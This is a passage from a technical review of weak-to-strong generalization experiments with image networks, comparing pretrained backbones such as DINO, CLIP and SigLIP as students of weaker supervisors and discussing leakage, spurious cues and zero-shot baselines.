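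*From Linear to Nonlinear*, by Oh, Song and Yun, shows how a student with random starting weights can also learn features that its supervisor lacks. Their artificial images contain two patches with class signals and one patch of noise. A linear network can learn the easy signals. Hard signals appear with either sign within a class, so their effects on a linear network's weights cancel. In their simulations, 40% of the images had only easy signals, 30% had only hard signals, and 30% had one of each. The linear supervisor performed at chance on the hard-only images, which limited its accuracy to about 85%.

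The supervisor labelled images containing both easy and hard signals correctly because of the easy ones, and the student learned the hard signals from those images. Each of the student's ReLU filters starts with a slight positive or negative overlap with a hard signal, and training strengthens that overlap in the same direction. Unlike in Yao and colleagues' model, the pull on a filter doesn't fade as its overlap shrinks, so a random start is enough. With 75 weakly labelled images, the student memorised the labels and did no better than its supervisor. With 2,000, it fitted the labels and still outperformed the supervisor. With 20,000, it came close to perfect accuracy early in training, then got worse.

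The same could happen with photographs. If AlexNet recognised many huskies by their coats, a student could learn the shape of a husky's ears from those correctly labelled pictures. The student could not learn a distinction this way if it never appeared alongside something AlexNet recognises.

Moniri and Hassani analyse a case between these extremes. The true labels depend on an easy direction and a hard one, and pretraining on related tasks has already aligned the student's hidden layer with the hard direction. After a training step on the supervisor's labels, the hidden layer is aligned with both directions. The student could not have learned the hard direction from those labels, so in this model its alignment with the hard direction comes from pretraining.

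### Image networks trained from scratch

Oh and colleagues also tested a randomly initialised student on very simple real images. They placed two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side, either both even or both odd, and trained networks to tell which. To create hard signals, they dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness. They also filled the borders with noise. The supervisor was a small fully connected network trained on 500 images, and the student was a convolutional network.

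| Weakly labelled images | Supervisor | Student | Standard deviation of student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 1.3 points |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.9 points |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 2.7 points |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 1.2 points |

Each result averages five runs, and only the gain at 1,000 images is clearly larger than the spread between runs. Oh and colleagues don't report a ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated.

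*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports larger gains on CIFAR-100. The students learned only from the predictions of smaller networks. The paper also gives the accuracy of the same student architectures trained from scratch on true labels, and this accuracy can serve as the ceiling. The table shows the results for ordinary distillation, which trains the student to match the supervisor's class probabilities.

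| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 | ResNet32×4 | 72.4% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 74% |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | WRN-40-2 | 72.4% | 76.5% | 77.2% | 84% |
| MobileNet-V2 | VGG13 | 66.9% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | ResNet50 | 66.9% | 73.3% | 80.4% | 48% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | ResNet32×4 | 74.4% | 78.3% | 79.9% | 70% |

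Guo and colleagues' students seem to have had no pretraining, yet they gained 3.8 to 6.5 points over their supervisors, about as much as the DINO students gained over AlexNet. However, the experiments follow standard distillation practice, in which the supervisor usually labels the same images it was trained on, so the students probably learned from much better labels than the supervisors' test accuracy suggests. The results show that a larger network can outperform its supervisor without pretraining, but not that it can correct the errors in a real set of weak labels.

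Experiments with artificial label noise suggest that a student trained from scratch can correct such errors, but that its accuracy depends heavily on when training stops. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) compares networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with 60% label noise against networks that first learned from the images without labels. The networks trained from scratch took longer to reach their best accuracy and then lost it quickly as they fitted the wrong labels. A student in that position has no true labels to use in deciding when to stop.

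With few labels, a network trained from scratch may perform poorly even when the labels don't come from a weak supervisor. In *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026), a network with random starting weights stalled near 40% validation accuracy when trained on 4,000 ordinary labelled images, while self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled survey images made training stable and accurate. A student without pretraining that reaches only 40% on ordinary labels would be unlikely to beat a supervisor with 60% accuracy, however well it averaged out label errors.

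### A test with partly pretrained backbones

No one seems to have published a version of the AlexNet experiment with a randomly initialised or partly pretrained backbone. Burns and colleagues' 40,000 images are probably too few to train a ViT-B/8 from scratch, but one could extend their design by training AlexNet on half of ImageNet's training set and using it to label the other half, about 640,000 images. One could then use DINO to pretrain a ViT-B/8 on that second half without labels, saving checkpoints from the random start to the end. Students started from each checkpoint would train on AlexNet's labels for those same images, so pretraining would add no new images.

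From each checkpoint, one would train a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned student on AlexNet's labels, then repeat both with true labels to get the ceilings. Held-out weak labels would determine when to stop training. The number of weak labels should vary from 40,000 to the full 640,000, because the theories differ most on its effect. If Yao and colleagues' model describes images well, students from early checkpoints should fail even with many weak labels, and the gain should appear abruptly at some later checkpoint. If pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels needed, the student fine-tuned from a random start should gradually catch up as the number of weak labels increases.

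All the students would share one architecture, so differences in capacity could not explain differences in their gains. Plotting each student's gain against its checkpoint's probe accuracy would test whether students gain more as the classes become more linearly separable, although later checkpoints would also have improved in other ways.

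## Comparing backbones

Although pretraining a network and saving its checkpoints would keep the architecture fixed, it takes a lot of compute. Comparing public backbones takes much less, but they usually differ in size, architecture, training images and training method at once. When one student gains more than another, any of these differences could be the reason.

### What to hold fixed

In a fair comparison, every student learns from the same weak labels on the same images. If each backbone had its own supervisor, the labels would contain different mistakes, and one student could look better only because its supervisor's mistakes were easier to correct.

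Accuracy also depends on where in the network researchers take the features from. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses linear probes on 18 datasets to compare families of vision transformers, each with 307 million parameters. For the standard ViT, probes on the final layer's output averaged 66.0% accuracy, and probes on the activations inside that layer averaged 68.2%. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the accuracies were 73.2% and 80.5%.

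A transformer also produces a separate feature vector for each patch, so the experimenter has to choose which vectors to use as the probe's input. *RADIO1D* (2026) classified ImageNet photographs from each vector separately, using nearest neighbours. DINOv3's vectors did better on average than those of SigLIP 2, a recent relative of CLIP, but three of SigLIP 2's vectors were unusually good summaries of the whole image. A probe on the average of all vectors might therefore rank the two backbones differently from a probe on the best vector.

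The probe should be the same for every backbone, because a change in probe training alone improved the ViT-B/8 student in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The learning rate can still vary, because features differ in scale and length. A fairer rule is to search the same range of settings for each backbone and choose by accuracy on held-out weak labels.

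*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) has a stricter design. It projects the features of eight frozen backbones to 512 dimensions and trains the same kind of classifier on each. The training data and evaluation are also the same, but the backbones still differ in pretraining images and, to some extent, in size.

A ranking of backbones may hold only for one kind of classifier. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) attached controlled versions of CLIP and DINO to language models that answer questions about images. With Vicuna-7B, the two scored almost the same on general questions, but with Qwen2-7B, CLIP scored 57.9% and DINO 54.0%.

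With a single supervisor, accuracy and gain rank the backbones in the same order, because gain subtracts the same number from each accuracy. PGR can give a different order, as it did for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8. A comparison should therefore report all three, along with each backbone's ceiling, which measures linear separability.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

AlexNet's 56.6% accuracy was already far below that of the 2021 DINO backbones, and the gap has grown since. The next table gives each backbone's ImageNet accuracy with a classifier trained on true labels. The DINO figures come from the linear probes of Caron and colleagues, and the rest come from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, are trained to match images with text.

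| Backbone | Accuracy | Points above AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 18.7 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 80.1% | 23.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 84.5% | 27.9 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.3% | 28.7 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 86.4% | 29.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 30.5 |

The last four figures appear under "finetuned settings", so they may reflect more training than a linear probe on frozen features. ImageNet results for DINOv3 are harder to compare. According to *CanViT* (2026), only the largest DINOv3 model, with 7 billion parameters, came with a trained ImageNet classifier. For the smaller models, the published accuracies were measured with ImageNet-ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the validation images.

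Most of the lead of DINO ViT-B/8 needs no trained classifier, since its nearest-neighbour accuracy of 77.4% is already 20.8 points above AlexNet.

The wide gap makes PGR steadier. With a ceiling 30.5 points above the supervisor, a half-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by only 1.6 points. In Burns and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiment, the same error would change it by 7 points. But the wide gap makes it easy for a modern backbone to beat an older one on gain. A SigLIP 2 student would need a PGR of only 25% to match the ViT-B/8 student's 7.6-point gain.

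Comparisons among the modern backbones have the opposite problem, because their accuracies are within 2.6 points of each other. If every student had a PGR of 40%, the best and worst students would differ by only about one point. Changes to the probe's training have moved the ViT-B/8 student's accuracy by more than that.

Separability also depends on the classes. The next table adds linear-probe results from *DINOv3* to those of *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* for five smaller datasets, including CUB (bird species) and DTD (textures).

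| Classes | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | DINOv3 7B | SigLIP ViT-g/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.0% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CUB | 86.7% | 83.7% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Food-101 | 92.7% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| DTD | 78.3% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Pets | 96.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% | 98.7% |

In both pairs, the backbone trained on images alone does better on CIFAR-100 and CUB, and the one trained with text does better on the other three. Over all 12 datasets in the DINOv3 comparison, the averages are nearly equal, at 93.0% for DINOv3 and 93.7% for SigLIP. We can't predict from such averages which backbone makes the better student on a particular task.

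### What each backbone saw in pretraining

A backbone trained without class labels can still have learned from images that were selected by class. DINO was trained on ImageNet, whose photographs were collected for each of 1,000 classes in nearly equal numbers. Its training data therefore included over a thousand pictures of most of the dog breeds among those classes, though without their labels.

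DINOv2 learned from a larger set, LVD-142M, which Oquab and colleagues assembled in several steps:

1. They gathered curated datasets, including the ImageNet-1k training images (the 1,000-class version), the larger ImageNet-22k, a landmark collection and several fine-grained datasets.
2. They collected 1.2 billion unique images from the web and removed near-duplicates, including near-duplicates of the test and validation images of every benchmark they used.
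3. They computed a feature vector for each image with a self-supervised network pretrained on ImageNet-22k.
4. For each image in a large curated dataset, they retrieved the most similar web images, typically four. For small datasets, they sampled from the cluster of web images nearest to each curated image.

This process uses no labels or captions, but it still fills the pretraining set with images that resemble the benchmarks. Removing near-duplicates stops the network from memorising test photographs, but many pictures of the same kinds of objects remain.

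| Backbone | Pretraining images | Labels or text | How the target classes could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, MAE | ImageNet-1k training images | None | People chose the images by class |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, web and curated | None | Similarity to ImageNet and other curated sets decided which web images to include |
| CLIP | 400 million web images | Captions | Captions often name the object |
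| SigLIP | WebLI, a web collection | Text paired with each image | Text often names the object |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet, often the 22k version | Class labels | Labels cover most of the 1,000 classes directly |

CLIP's training captions name so many objects that it can classify ImageNet images from the class names alone, without training on ImageNet labels. A ConvNeXt student pretrained on ImageNet-22k has had even more direct exposure, because it has already learned from true labels for most of the classes that AlexNet is supposed to teach it. A gain by that student on ImageNet would show that weak labels can recover distinctions the network already learned from true labels, which is much less informative than a gain from label-free features.

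### The dispute over leakage in DINO

Burns and colleagues claim that the DINO experiment is free of pretraining leakage, because DINO received no direct supervision for ImageNet or any other classification task. They need such an experiment because their language models may have been trained on the test questions, and they worry that future models will have capabilities that were never demonstrated in their training data. If so, results on tasks the models had already seen would be too optimistic.

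The best defence of the claim is that DINO was pretrained without labels. A language model might have read a science question and its answer on a forum, and weak supervision might then only need to make it recall the answer. DINO had to learn from the images alone which ones belong together, which is close to what Burns and colleagues mean by latent knowledge. The students were also trained and tested on validation images, which were not part of DINO's pretraining.

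However, Burns and colleagues' definition of leakage includes tasks that a model has observed "at least indirectly", and ImageNet's selection by class is indirect exposure to the task. The selection affects which distinctions are common in the data the network learns from. If a collection holds equal numbers of huskies and malamutes, features that separate the two breeds help predict one crop of a photograph from another more often than they would in a random sample of the web. Oquab and colleagues note that earlier attempts to pretrain on uncurated images usually produced much worse features. This suggests that curation contributes a good deal to feature quality, though uncurated collections also contain more low-quality images.

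The choice of method is a smaller source of leakage. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO, compares it with its rivals by their accuracy on the ImageNet evaluation images after pretraining on ImageNet-1k. Researchers develop and select such methods partly by this score, so DINO was already known to separate ImageNet's classes well. Burns and colleagues used the same 50,000 evaluation images for their students.

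The claim of no leakage is correct if leakage means exposure to the labels, but it is too strong under the paper's own definition. DINO has much less leakage than CLIP or a supervised backbone, but it has some. It would be more accurate to say that the experiment has no label leakage.

Selecting pretraining data by class matters more for the analogy with future AI systems than for the effect of separability. A frozen backbone can pass on what it learned only through its features, so the selection is one reason the classes are separable, and separability can still explain the gain. But nobody could select pretraining data this way without yet knowing the relevant classes. To measure how much the selection contributes, one could remove 100 of ImageNet's classes, pretrain DINO on the rest, and train students on AlexNet's labels for the removed classes. If the gains on those classes stayed about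 the same, the defence would be much stronger.

### Five backbones on images with misleading cues

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ran the widest comparison of image backbones as both supervisors and students. They froze five backbones (ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16) and trained only a classifier on top of each. In each of the ten possible pairs, the more accurate backbone was the student. Because accuracy depends on the dataset, a backbone could be the student on one dataset and the supervisor on another.

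Each of their datasets has a cue that usually agrees with the label but doesn't determine it:

| Dataset | Label | Misleading cue | Minority share in original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine broad object classes | Background typical of the class | 0% |

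The minority share is the proportion of images in which the cue points to the wrong label. In the original Waterbirds training data, 56 waterbirds appear on land and 1,057 on water. Liu and colleagues made BG-COCO by placing cats and dogs in front of scene photographs. The test sets are balanced, so a classifier that relies on the cue does badly on them. Liu and colleagues report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where the classifier does worst. ImageNet-9 has no clear worst group.

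Liu and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, training the supervisor on balanced data in one and on data with the original imbalance in the other. In both, they varied the minority share in the student's images and measured how the student's gain changed.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose with the student's minority share | Imbalanced supervisor: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|
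| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 (worst group: 10) | 7 of 10 (worst group: 8) |
| BFFHQ | 10 of 10 (worst group: 9) | 8 of 10 (worst group: 7) |
| BG-COCO | 9 of 10 (worst group: 10) | 8 of 10 (worst group: 7) |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first result is easy to explain, since relying on the cue helps the student less when its images are more balanced. The second result is that, surprisingly, giving the student more balanced images usually reduced its gain when the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data. When both models used data with the original imbalance, the gain averaged over all pairs was positive on every dataset.

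Liu and colleagues mainly show whether each pair's gain rose or fell, not how large it was. Their counts therefore show when most pairs gain more, but not which of the five backbones makes the best student.

### Why matching imbalance helps

Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by extending the intrinsic-dimension account of *Discrepancies are Virtue*. Both models can represent the true answer, and all errors come from noise in the supervisor's labels. The features encode both the core of the image, such as the bird, and whether the background is typical. The supervisor's features mix the two more than the student's do.

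Let $\eta_w$, $\eta_s$ and $\eta_t$ be the minority shares in the supervisor's training data, the student's images and the test set. In the simplest case, the two models record the background in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited images. The errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } c\left(p + (\eta_t-\eta_w)^2 S\right) \qquad \text{student: } c\left(1 + (\eta_s-\eta_w)^2 S\right)$$

Here $c$ grows with the label noise and shrinks as the supervisor gets more labels. The exponent-like details aside, $p$ is one more than the number of directions in which the supervisor represents the background, and $S$ measures how far apart the supervisor places typical and untypical images.

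A fitted regression is most accurate near the average of its training data. The student can't represent the supervisor's dependence on background, so it learns the supervisor's prediction for an image with the average background in the student's set. That prediction is most accurate when the student's and supervisor's training sets have the same average background, which happens at $\eta_s = \eta_w$.

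With a balanced test set, $\eta_t = 0.5$, the gain divided by $c$ is

$$p - 1 + S\left[(0.5-\eta_w)^2 - (\eta_s-\eta_w)^2\right]$$

Suppose $p = 3$ and $S = 20$. If both minority shares are 5%, the gain is 6.05. If the supervisor's share is 5% and the student's is 50%, the square terms cancel and the gain is 2. If the supervisor's share is 50% and the student's is 5%, the gain is −2.05, so the student is worse than its supervisor even with unlimited images. Overlap in how the two models represent the background changes these numbers and usually reduces the gain.

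The theory covers regression with noisy labels and the experiments cover classification with real networks, so they agree only on the direction of the effect. The result still bears on separability, because a frozen pair of backbones has the same features at every minority share, yet the gain rises or falls with the data. A backbone's probe accuracy therefore can't determine the gain without information about how the supervisor's mistakes are distributed.

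### The remedy

To repair the failures, Liu and colleagues train the student twice. After the usual training on weak labels, they keep only the images on which the student is most confident, between 20% and all of them, and train again on the weak labels for those images. The second round uses the generalized cross-entropy loss

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is now the probability that the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives a weak label a probability of 1%, ordinary cross-entropy charges a loss of 4.6, and the new loss at $q = 0.7$ charges 1.4. A label the student strongly disagrees with therefore has less influence on it.

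The method needs no information about which images belong to the minority. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases, where each case is one pair on one dataset under one of two settings. The next table gives the mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 80% to 84% accuracy counts as 5%.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, imbalanced student data: average / worst group | Imbalanced supervisor, balanced student data: average / worst group |
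|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% / – | 11.2% / – |

Pairs that included MAE produced the largest single improvements, up to 24%, and all three failures. The failures were MAE with CLIP on BFFHQ, and MAE with DINOv2 and MAE with ConvNeXt on BG-COCO. All three had an imbalanced supervisor and balanced student data.

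In that setting, the images on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and the supervisor had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Keeping only these images lowers the student's minority share towards the supervisor's, in line with the theory, and removes many of the mislabelled minority images. When Liu and colleagues trained on all the images instead, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 4.8 points. Using ordinary cross-entropy instead of the new loss lowered it by only 1.0 point. The method also did better on Waterbirds than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, with a mean relative improvement in average accuracy that was 5 to 6 percentage points higher.

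The improvements are probably somewhat overestimated. Liu and colleagues searched 14 combinations of settings in one condition and 9 in the other, and set aside a fifth of the balanced test data for validation where needed. If the true labels of those validation data guided the search, the student benefited from information that a weakly supervised student would not have.

For data of this kind, the ceiling also needs balanced true labels. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%. Retraining only the final layer on held-out data with equal groups raised it to 91.1%. The features already separated the birds, but the original classifier gave too much weight to the background. A ceiling measured on imbalanced labels would have made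 the features look worse than they were. The paper also found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected worst-group accuracy, so backbones differ in how well they separate the true classes from the cue.

### Comparisons that can test separability

The AlexNet experiment gave two DINO students the same supervisor. Both backbones learned from the same images by the same method, so data and overlap with ImageNet's classes can't explain ViT-B/8's larger gain. Size and architecture could, as could the probes' training times, which differed in the original experiment. Students also share a supervisor in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the weakest of the five backbones on each dataset supervises the other four. But these backbones differ in more ways. For example, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 is far larger than CLIP ViT-B/32 and learned from different images, without captions. On ImageNet-9, whose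 classes are groups of ImageNet classes, the supervised backbones had also already been trained on the task.

Comparing large backbones with one another can control for size. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) lists 303 million parameters for DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L, 304 million for CLIP-L and 316 million for SigLIP 2-L, compared with 25 million for ResNet-50. Students built on the four large networks would differ little in capacity but would still differ in pretraining data and in the use of text.

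The older ImageNet backbones allow a stricter test because some differ only in training method. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* reports that, among ViT-S networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, DINO beat other methods by 3.5 points with linear probes and 7.9 points with nearest neighbours. If separability drives the gain, the DINO student should gain more than the others under the same AlexNet labels. Among ResNet-50 networks, DINO only matched the best earlier methods on linear probing, so students built on DINO and on those methods should gain about the same.

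The comparison would also need to measure how similar each backbone is to AlexNet, since a student that can reproduce AlexNet's mistakes gains less. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, survey evidence that networks trained differently often learn similar features. Supervised and self-supervised networks are most alike in their middle layers and differ more in the final ones, where a probe usually takes its features.

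A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For the same $n$ images, one computes an $n \times n$ table of inner products between the images' features in each network, centres both tables, and calls them $K$ and $L$:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KK)\,\text{tr}(LL)}}$$

CKA is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that match up to rotation and scale. Because its tables are indexed by images, the networks' features can have different lengths, so CKA doesn't need the random matrix that weakened the overlap results on face photographs. But CKA is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish the student's ability to copy AlexNet from AlexNet's ability to copy the student. If AlexNet's features were a small part of a much richer set in the student, CKA could be low even though the student could reproduce AlexNet exactly.

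Two backbones are enough to test whether weak-to-strong gains follow probe accuracy, because the better backbone differs between datasets. SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 separates the classes of ImageNet and Food-101 better than DINOv2 ViT-L/14, while DINOv2 is better on CIFAR-100 and CUB. One could train a weak supervisor for each dataset, train both backbones on its labels, and check whether the backbone with the higher probe accuracy gains more. Each network's size and architecture stay the same across datasets, so a general advantage of one network could not explain a reversal in the gains. Overlap with the pretraining data could explain it, since captions may name dishes more reliably than bird species, but that overlap would also have to act through the features.

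## CLIP students and their text encoder

Unlike DINO, CLIP and SigLIP have a text encoder as well as the image encoder that serves as the backbone. Together, the two encoders can sort images into named classes with no training on the task. A CLIP student can therefore classify every image before it sees a weak label, often better than its supervisor can. This means the student can outperform its supervisor without learning anything from it, which changes what a weak-to-strong gain means.

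### Classifying from class names

Researchers call this zero-shot classification. It takes four steps:

1. Write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and run it through the text encoder to get an embedding $t_k$, a list of numbers.
2. Run the image through the image encoder to get an embedding $f$ of the same length.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between $f$ and every $t_k$.
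4. Predict the class whose text is most similar to the image.

A softmax turns the similarities into class probabilities:

$$p(k \mid f) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar text. Because wording affects the result, researchers often write several texts per class. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), for example, puts each class name into a set of templates such as "an infograph of the {class}", averages the text embeddings and rescales the average to length 1.

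CLIP's zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier on the normalised image features, with weights that the text encoder computes from words instead of labelled images. The best linear classifier on those features is at least as accurate, so zero-shot accuracy is a lower bound on how linearly separable the classes are. A probe trained on few or inaccurate labels can still do worse than the zero-shot classifier.

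A CLIP student should have to beat its own zero-shot accuracy as well as its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 60%, CLIP gets 72% from class names alone, the student ends at 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. By the usual measures, the student gains 10 points and has a PGR of 50%, although training on the weak labels made CLIP 2 points worse.

### Class prototype learning

Li, Erfani and colleagues ran the main experiment with CLIP students in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*. They used DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes of object in six visual styles, or domains. According to *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), which introduced the dataset, the images in five of the domains came from web searches for a class name combined with a domain name. The sixth domain, Quickdraw, consists of 500 drawings per class by players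 of an online game.

Li and colleagues treat each domain as a separate task. The supervisor, a ResNet or a vision transformer, trains on the domain's training set with true labels and then labels 80% of the domain's test set. Excluding the part kept for tuning, the student trains on between about 27 images per class in Clipart and 97 in Real. As the paper describes the procedure, final accuracy is measured on the whole test set, including the images the student trained on. This may be a notation error. If it isn't, the ceilings are too high, because the ceiling models trained on the true labels of most of their test images.

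The method they propose, class prototype learning, trains one vector per class:

1. Set each class's prototype to the text embedding of "a photo of a {label}".
2. Keep the image encoder frozen and put the text encoder aside, since training no longer needs it.
3. Score an image by its cosine similarity to each prototype.
4. Turn these scores, and the supervisor's raw class scores (its logits), into probabilities $p^s$ and $p^w$ with a softmax at the same temperature.
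5. Compute the loss $\sum_k p^w_k \log(p^w_k/p^s_k)$, which is zero when the student matches the supervisor.
6. Adjust only the prototypes to reduce the loss.

The sum in step 5 is the ordinary KL divergence, although the paper uses the notation for the reversed one. The temperature in step 4 limits how confident the student can be. With 345 classes and $\tau = 1$, a perfect match to one prototype and a perfect mismatch to all the others would give a probability of only 2%.

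Like a linear probe, a prototype student is a linear classifier on frozen features. The main difference is that it starts as the zero-shot classifier, rather than with no information about the classes as an ordinary probe does, so Medvedev and colleagues' lower bound on student error doesn't apply to it.

### Results on DomainNet

The table compares prototype learning with a linear probe trained by ordinary distillation. Both use the same CLIP model and five random seeds.

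| Domain | Supervisor | Ceiling | Distilled probe | Prototype student | PGR, prototype student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.15% | 74.27% | 70.69% | 73.10% | 84% |
| Infograph | 31.71% | 50.84% | 35.78% | 46.14% | 75% |
| Painting | 67.90% | 72.24% | 68.28% | 71.80% | 90% |
| Quickdraw | 46.70% | 49.92% | 48.15% | 47.96% | 39% |
| Real | 85.10% | 85.34% | 83.66% | 85.41% | – |
| Sketch | 52.26% | 66.64% | 59.88% | 64.01% | 82% |

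On Real, only 0.24 points separate the supervisor from the ceiling, so PGR is meaningless there (129% for the prototype student and −600% for the probe). The table omits the probe's PGR for the other domains because Li and colleagues appear to have measured the ceiling with prototype learning, the most accurate of their methods on true labels. The probe's own ceiling would presumably be lower.

Prototype learning beat the probe in every domain except Quickdraw, where the probe was 0.19 points ahead. Prototype learning's lead was largest on Infograph, at more than 10 points. Other ways of training on the same weak labels did worse still. A probe trained with ordinary cross-entropy on hard labels was less accurate than its supervisor in five of the six domains. Adding the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which reinforces a student's own predictions, lowered the probe's accuracy on Infograph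 to 18.37%, more than 13 points below the supervisor. The loss doesn't help a probe trained from scratch because the probe starts with no good predictions to reinforce.

### The missing zero-shot baseline

Li and colleagues remark that CLIP has a lower zero-shot ability on Quickdraw, but they give no zero-shot accuracy for any domain. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *CLAP* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) both report zero-shot accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 on DomainNet with plain prompts. Feng and colleagues also list a second set of zero-shot results, up to 6 points lower, but don't make clear which backbone produced them. The next table gives the full range.

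| Domain | Published zero-shot accuracy | Prototype student minus zero-shot | Prototype student minus supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.8–71.4% | +1.7 to +5.3 | +6.0 |
| Infograph | 42.6–48.7% | −2.6 to +3.5 | +14.4 |
| Painting | 55.2–66.6% | +5.2 to +16.6 | +3.9 |
| Quickdraw | 12.5–14.9% | +33.1 to +35.5 | +1.3 |
| Real | 81.7–83.4% | +2.0 to +3.7 | +0.3 |
| Sketch | 58.6–64.2% | −0.2 to +5.4 | +11.8 |

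Comparing the student with its supervisor and with zero-shot CLIP, which uses only the class names, leads to opposite conclusions. The student's gain over its supervisor is largest on Infograph, but it may be no better there than zero-shot CLIP, which was already 11 to 17 points more accurate than the supervisor. On Quickdraw, the student barely beats its supervisor but is more than 30 points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP, so it learned a great deal from the weak labels.

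These differences are approximate, because the test images may not match and Li and colleagues do not name the CLIP model behind their main results. That model is probably smaller than ViT-B/16, because its ceiling in the main table is 74.27%, while the ViT-B/16 ceiling in a separate test on Clipart is 76.89%. If it is smaller, the lower zero-shot figures are closer to the right baseline, and the student's true gain over zero-shot on Infograph would be a few points.

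The separate test, which allows a cleaner comparison, used a supervisor with 57.45% accuracy to train a ViT-B/16 student that reached 75.12%. Published zero-shot accuracy for that backbone on Clipart is between 70.5% and 71.4%, so the student is 17.7 points better than its supervisor but only about 4 points better than CLIP was before training. The student closed about 70% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and its ceiling.

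Results on a second dataset, OfficeHome, look worse against this baseline. The zero-shot column again combines the ViT-B/16 figures from the two papers.

| OfficeHome domain | Supervisor | Prototype student | Ceiling | Zero-shot, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 54.78% | 70.45% | 79.10% | 80.1–83.2% |
| Clipart | 50.45% | 66.98% | 65.34% | 63.7–68.7% |
| Product | 63.12% | 80.34% | 85.01% | 86.3–89.9% |
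| Real-World | 66.95% | 85.67% | 87.23% | 87.6–89.8% |

The students beat their supervisors by 16 to 19 points, but in three of the four domains they are less accurate than zero-shot ViT-B/16. Even the ceilings are lower in those domains. A smaller CLIP backbone could explain a few points of the gap. On Art, though, the student is at least 9.7 points behind, so training on the weak labels may well have made CLIP less accurate.

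The zero-shot baseline's accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. Feng and colleagues added a domain word, as in "an infograph photo of a" followed by the class name, and average accuracy over five DomainNet domains rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. On Infograph it reached 52.6%, above the ceiling of Li and colleagues' students. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) tried the phrase "a random style of a" instead, which slightly raised accuracy with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP but generally lowered it with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Choosing the prompt by its accuracy on true labels gives the baseline information that the student doesn't get, so the wording should be fixed in advance.

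### Five supervisors, one student accuracy

Li and colleagues also kept the student the same and changed the supervisor, on Clipart only. The ceiling was 74.27% throughout.

| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Distilled probe | Prototype student | PGR, prototype student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.33% | 65.89% | 71.91% | 90% |
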